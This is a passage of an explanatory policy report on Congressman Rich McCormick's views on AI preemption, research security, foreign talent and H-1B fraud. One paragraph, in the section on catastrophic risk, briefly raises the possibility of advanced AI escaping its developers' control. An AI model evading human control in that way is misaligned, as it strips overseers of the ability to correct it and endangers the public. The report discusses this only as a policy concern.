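- **June:** Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and it also addresses catastrophic risks, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who led the task force with Obernolte, objected to the three-year override.
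- **July:** Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI, so Georgia's chatbot law would probably survive. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

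Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026, and Democrats take over the House in January. A federal floor would do little for the small developers McCormick is concerned about, because they would still have to learn each state's stricter rules. He has no known public position on the FRONTIER Act or on Trahan's proposal.

### What rules would he accept?

McCormick accepts some regulation of AI. In May 2025 he said the country would have to decide on national "guardrails", and that these would change over time because no one has thought of some of the problems yet. Route Fifty reported that he accepted the need for some safety measures and penalties, and gave as an example the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed two days earlier. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. McCormick was concerned about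 how to write such laws clearly enough for a judge or jury to apply. The criminal penalties fit his general outlook because they punish a harmful use of AI without regulating how developers build it.

He also stands by the House task force's December 2024 report, in which 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats made 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Obernolte said at the January hearing that the recommendations included giving researchers more access to computing power, paying for AI education in schools and strengthening the science of testing AI systems. The report described preemption as a tool that raises complex legal questions and recommended a study of the existing rules in each sector, but it didn't call for a moratorium. At Hudson, McCormick asked whether anyone in the room had read the report, answered "Nope" himself, and complained that its strategy was being sidetracked.

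He said he would oppose government stakes in companies, like the one in Intel, whichever party was in power, though he accepts past rescues in which companies paid the government back. Nextgov/FCW's *House Republican questions government stake in tech companies* (2025) noted that this put him at odds with the Trump administration, though he shares its light approach to regulation. Lofgren has attacked the Intel stake too, calling it socialism.

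McCormick's objection to a world AI organisation led by China would apply to any outside regulator. He told the Hudson audience that the United States puts itself at a disadvantage whenever someone else regulates it while it is ahead. He wants to share information freely with close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia, but he didn't propose any common rules with them.

### Fifty states, fifty ways

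In the same talk, McCormick said the American republic succeeded because people can watch fifty states try fifty approaches and copy the best one, and that this holds for AI as much as for energy. The 17 Republican governors had made nearly the same argument against the moratorium he supported.

His best reply would be that state experiments work when their effects stay inside the state. Georgia can try a new way of running its schools without changing anything in Alabama. But an AI model is usually one product sold across the country. Its developer may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to maintain several versions, in which case California could end up making policy for Georgia.

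This is a good argument for national rules on how companies build and test their models. It is weaker for chatbots that talk to children, because a company can adjust its age checks and warnings by state, as gambling sites do. It is also no reason to oppose Senate Bill 37, which applied only to public bodies in Georgia. State experiments can also favour the industry. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, told the January hearing that his state has its own AI agency and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

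### Could AI itself cause a catastrophe?

McCormick has said very little about this. In his Hudson talk, he treated AI as a source of wealth and military power and didn't mention safety testing or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. At the January hearing, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Kratsios favoured federal research on the problem but opposed regulating "hypothetical harms". McCormick spoke next and turned to chip exports. He has made no known statement on the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026.

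His silence doesn't show what he believes, but it leaves a gap in his argument about China. Moving fast is a sensible response if the main danger is that the world adopts Chinese technology, but if advanced AI could escape its developers' control, an American company rushing to stay ahead could cause that disaster itself. McCormick could answer that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, so everyone is safer when the Americans lead. That would be a serious argument, but it works only if those developers use their lead to test their systems properly, and he hasn't said what would make them do so.

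## How would he protect American research and still draw foreign talent?

McCormick wants lighter rules for AI companies, but he wants universities to guard their federally funded research more closely. He describes the openness of American universities as a national strength that attracts many of the world's best researchers, but also allows some of them to take home work that American taxpayers paid for. Most of what he says about this concerns science in general, with AI as one example.

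### The hearing of March 2025

On 5 March 2025 McCormick chaired his subcommittee for the first time, at a hearing on research security, or stopping foreign governments from taking or exploiting research. He said that America's ability to collect talent had also made it a target, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Assessing the Threat to U.S. Funded Research* (2026). He called American research institutions an "all-you-can-eat buffet" for rivals and said the CCP urges its people to "pick flowers in foreign lands to make honey in China". The slogan seems to have come from the Chinese military, which used it about its own scientists abroad, but McCormick's written statement applied it to everyone from professors to schoolchildren.

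At the start and end of the hearing, he named AI and quantum technology as fields in which the United States had to protect its lead.

McCormick also said that when he taught at Georgia Tech and Morehouse a couple of decades earlier, he helped the FBI investigate a foreign instructor, whom it arrested for stealing secrets. He didn't name the instructor or the country involved. The story is a reason to take theft seriously, but one old case can't support his claim that the problem has since got worse.

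He proposed adding security requirements to the terms of research grants. Universities would have to certify that they had done background checks on staff, and the government would act against those that broke the terms.

Emilia Sykes of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that America came to lead the world in science by creating "a welcoming research environment". She accepted that China exploits this openness, but she didn't want the response to change how American science works. She cited the University of Akron, in her district, where chemists worked with colleagues around the world on the research behind a new federally funded centre for polymers.

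### How does American research reach China?

The three witnesses disagreed about how much scientific cooperation with China to cut off. John Sargent, who had retired from the Congressional Research Service, wanted the government to presume that such cooperation is against the national interest. He would allow exceptions only for cooperation that was indispensable, impossible with any other partner, and more useful to the United States than to China.

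Jeffrey Stoff, a former government analyst who runs the Center for Research Security & Integrity, offered the most concrete evidence. He conservatively estimated that American institutions had worked with Chinese military bodies, weapons makers and defence universities on more than 27,000 articles in five years. Most such partnerships are legal, because only NASA and the Defense Department restrict the use of their research money for work with China. Stoff said most of the problem on campuses does not involve espionage or theft.

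Maria Zuber, a geophysicist who advises the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought students posed a fairly low risk because they work on research that will be published anyway. She supported stricter vetting of visa applicants but knew of no evidence that students were widely involved in anything illicit. She cited DeepSeek as a sign that restrictions may delay Chinese progress but won't stop it, and said the United States had to win "by running faster".

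Stoff's evidence supports McCormick's worry more than his remedy. A background check might expose an instructor with hidden ties to the Chinese army, but it wouldn't stop an American professor with a clean record from openly writing a paper with a Chinese weapons laboratory. Grant terms that forbid such partnerships would stop this, at least for government-funded work. Stoff wanted to start by restricting the riskiest partnerships. McCormick's idea of enforceable grant terms could easily include this, but his questions were about foreign students.

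Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, warned against repeating the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from Trump's first term. She said it had disproportionately targeted scientists of Chinese descent and driven talent away. Zuber said the programme found very little espionage in universities, and researchers who broke the rules should lose their federal funding for five years. The penalty she proposed fits McCormick's approach because it enforces the terms of a grant without treating a failure to disclose as spying.

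### Do foreign students go home?

McCormick asked why universities hire so many foreign graduate students when Americans are available. He said that up to half of those hired come from abroad and then go back. Sargent cited prestige, useful connections and money, and agreed that the practice leaves fewer Americans qualified to become professors. Zuber answered that MIT accepts all the top American students who apply. She thinks the shortage starts earlier. A children's robotics contest fills a school gym in the United States and a stadium in China, and only a third of Americans who graduate in science and technology go on to work in those fields.

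McCormick also said that the American university system ranks outside the world's top 30. But American universities dominate the international rankings, and that is a large part of why foreigners apply to them. He may have been thinking of schoolchildren's test scores.

At Hudson that November he said the United States had half a million students from China and India, and that most would go home and compete against it. This is wrong for doctoral students, as he had already heard in March. Zuber told him that more than 80 percent of Chinese doctoral students stay after graduating, and Zoe Lofgren put the share at nearly 80 percent for all foreign-born doctoral graduates in science and technology. Surveys by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic science outside medicine, have long shown that roughly four in five Chinese and Indian science and engineering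 doctoral graduates are still in the country five years later.

McCormick's claim may be true of the whole half million, since most of them are taking shorter degrees and find it harder to stay. But doctoral students are the most likely to work on federally funded research, so they matter most for research security. Some graduates leave because they can't get a visa, and Zuber thought more Chinese doctoral graduates would stay if American policy were more supportive. If McCormick fears that graduates will compete against the United States from abroad, the obvious remedy is to let more of them stay.

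High stay rates suggest that the United States keeps much of the benefit of training foreign scientists. They don't remove the need for security checks, though, because a scientist who stays can still send results to China.

### What must universities do now?

McCormick's second hearing on research security, on 18 December 2025, examined two sets of requirements. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Research Security* (2025) describes both. President Trump issued the first, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), in January 2021. Under it, agencies must require research security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal money. These institutions must train their staff and have policies for disclosing foreign affiliations, outside funding and conflicts of interest.

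The second is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which is best known for subsidising chip factories. It requires institutions it funds to certify that they have such security policies. It also bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from receiving federal research money. Governments such as China's use these programs to reward researchers for passing on their work.

The NSF tightened its own rules in October 2025. Universities must now assess their research security and keep copies of senior researchers' foreign contracts, which the NSF can demand to see. They must also train everyone paid from a grant and store data on secure systems. A university that does not comply could lose eligibility for federal research money.

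Rebecca Keiser, the NSF's research security chief, testified in *Research Security* (2025) that senior researchers must certify every year that they belong to no malign talent programme. The NSF has also begun to check grant proposals for national security risks, starting with quantum research, and is paying a team in Virginia to work out how to assess threats to AI research.

McCormick complained that universities had found the federal guidance "confusing, inconsistent, or incomplete", according to *ICYMI*, a summary of the hearing by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. The dates support his complaint, since the White House took a year to issue its first guidance on NSPM-33 and published guidelines for university security programmes only in July 2024. Zuber and Stoff, who disagreed about much else, had both told him in March that the guidance was still too vague.

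In June 2025 McCormick and two fellow Republican chairmen asked the Government Accountability Office to review how agencies and universities were applying the rules, and blamed the Biden administration for the delay (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Committee Leaders Seek GAO Oversight of Research Security Standards*). Most of the delay did happen under Biden. But 14 departments and agencies had been working since October 2024 on a single certification that would satisfy them all, and in December 2025 Keiser still didn't expect them to agree until early 2026.

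The chairmen also asked how anyone would measure whether the rules work. Keiser testified that the NSF was still paying for studies of how large the risks are. Without an estimate of those risks as a baseline, neither McCormick nor his critics can show whether stricter rules have reduced the losses.

In *Ranking Member Sykes' Opening Statement at Hearing on Research Security*, Sykes (2025) argued that the Trump administration was itself the threat. She objected to a 15 percent cap that science agencies were imposing on indirect costs, the part of a grant that covers buildings and administration. That money pays the university officers who enforce research security. COSSA reported that the NSF's own research security office had shrunk from seven staff to three, not counting Keiser. The law requires four, and a fourth was about to start.

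Jay Tilden, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, said at the same hearing that his department's work on research security had improved steadily under both presidents. Even so, Sykes's point about indirect costs is hard to answer, because Congress can't expect universities to check more people while the government cuts the funding for those checks.

### Biotechnology

In September 2026 McCormick and Brian Babin, the full committee's chairman, wrote to the NSF, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health about biotechnology research and security, asking what weaknesses the agencies had found and what new powers they needed (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Babin McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*). They listed the combination of AI and biotechnology among the advances that bring both opportunities and security risks.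 Six days later McCormick chaired a hearing on high-risk biological research and the biotechnology race with the CCP (Office of Congressman Rich McCormick's *Latest News*).

In the letters, McCormick asked for stronger safeguards against "negligent or malicious actors". So he accepts that careless biology research can be dangerous whoever does it, though he has not said this about AI.

He has also tried to get more Americans trained. In May 2026, according to Capitol Releases' *Richard McCormick*, he and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced a package of bills on the shortage of biotechnology workers. One bill would direct the NSF to support biotechnology job training. Training Americans is a better answer to the shortage Zuber described than asking universities to turn foreigners away.

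### Which foreigners would he let in?

McCormick said at Hudson that the United States owes its great advantage over the rest of the world to imported talent, citing Elon Musk as an example. He said his district had the highest median income of any held by a Republican, and credited its immigrants, including about 120,000 Indians. He wanted the country to set immigration each year according to need, in farming, hotels and healthcare as well as technology. But he said some Americans were struggling to find entry-level jobs in AI.

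He didn't explain how the government would measure need. Officials would have to predict which workers the economy will need, and McCormick thinks governments are bad at the similar task of choosing which companies to back. When Jason Hsu asked about Trump's new $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, McCormick didn't say whether he supported it.

On 6 October 2026 he asked Vice President JD Vance and three cabinet secretaries to investigate suspected H-1B fraud in and around his district, which he called a "suspected hotspot". Bilkul Online's *US lawmaker seeks probe into H-1B visa fraud* (2026) reports that he accused some employers of using fraud to hire foreigners for less than the market wage, at the expense of American graduates. He added that these workers are open to abuse because they need the job to keep their immigration status. He cited reports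 from constituents and others, and recent federal investigations in the area. Sorace (2026) reports in *Trump admin launches its first major H-1B visa fraud investigation* that the Labor Department's inspector general had already issued dozens of subpoenas in a wider inquiry.

The letter is compatible with his praise of foreign talent. Congress limits most new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, so each fraudulent application can take a place from an honest one. But the H-1B is one of the main ways for foreign graduates of American universities to stay and work. If an investigation turned into a general crackdown, it would send home the people McCormick fears as competitors. Prosecuting fraud would leave workers at honest companies just as dependent on their jobs. Giving them more time to find a new job after losing one would help them more directly.

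### Strict with universities, lenient with companies?

McCormick can defend treating universities more strictly than companies because a university that takes public money accepts conditions with it, whereas most AI companies spend their investors' money. He told the March hearing that federal research rules are both too "burdensome" and too "lenient". The evidence supports both criticisms. Universities have had to satisfy each agency separately, yet most of their researchers remain free to work with Chinese weapons laboratories. A single certification would spare universities from dealing with each agency separately, much as McCormick wants a national AI law to spare companies from following fifty sets of state rules.

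But his argument about the cost of regulation also applies to universities. Zuber said that research security had forced MIT to hire many more compliance staff, and small colleges, like small companies, can less easily afford them. According to the background paper for his own December hearing, American institutions are at a disadvantage because rivals don't bear the same compliance costs, which is also his objection to rules for AI companies.

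He is also inconsistent about copying. At the March hearing he feared that rivals who take university research could end American dominance, yet at Hudson he dismissed copiers as already behind. He might say that universities hold some of the advanced technology he wants to protect, but Zuber told him that MIT does no classified research on campus and that its work will eventually become public.

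The most advanced AI research now happens inside companies, and Sargent told the March hearing that industry also needed to protect its work better. McCormick's H.R. 1486 would punish foreigners who steal that work but wouldn't require companies to protect it. He came closer in October 2026 with the Common-Sense Cloud Security Act, which would have a federal agency write new standards for protecting sensitive data in the cloud.
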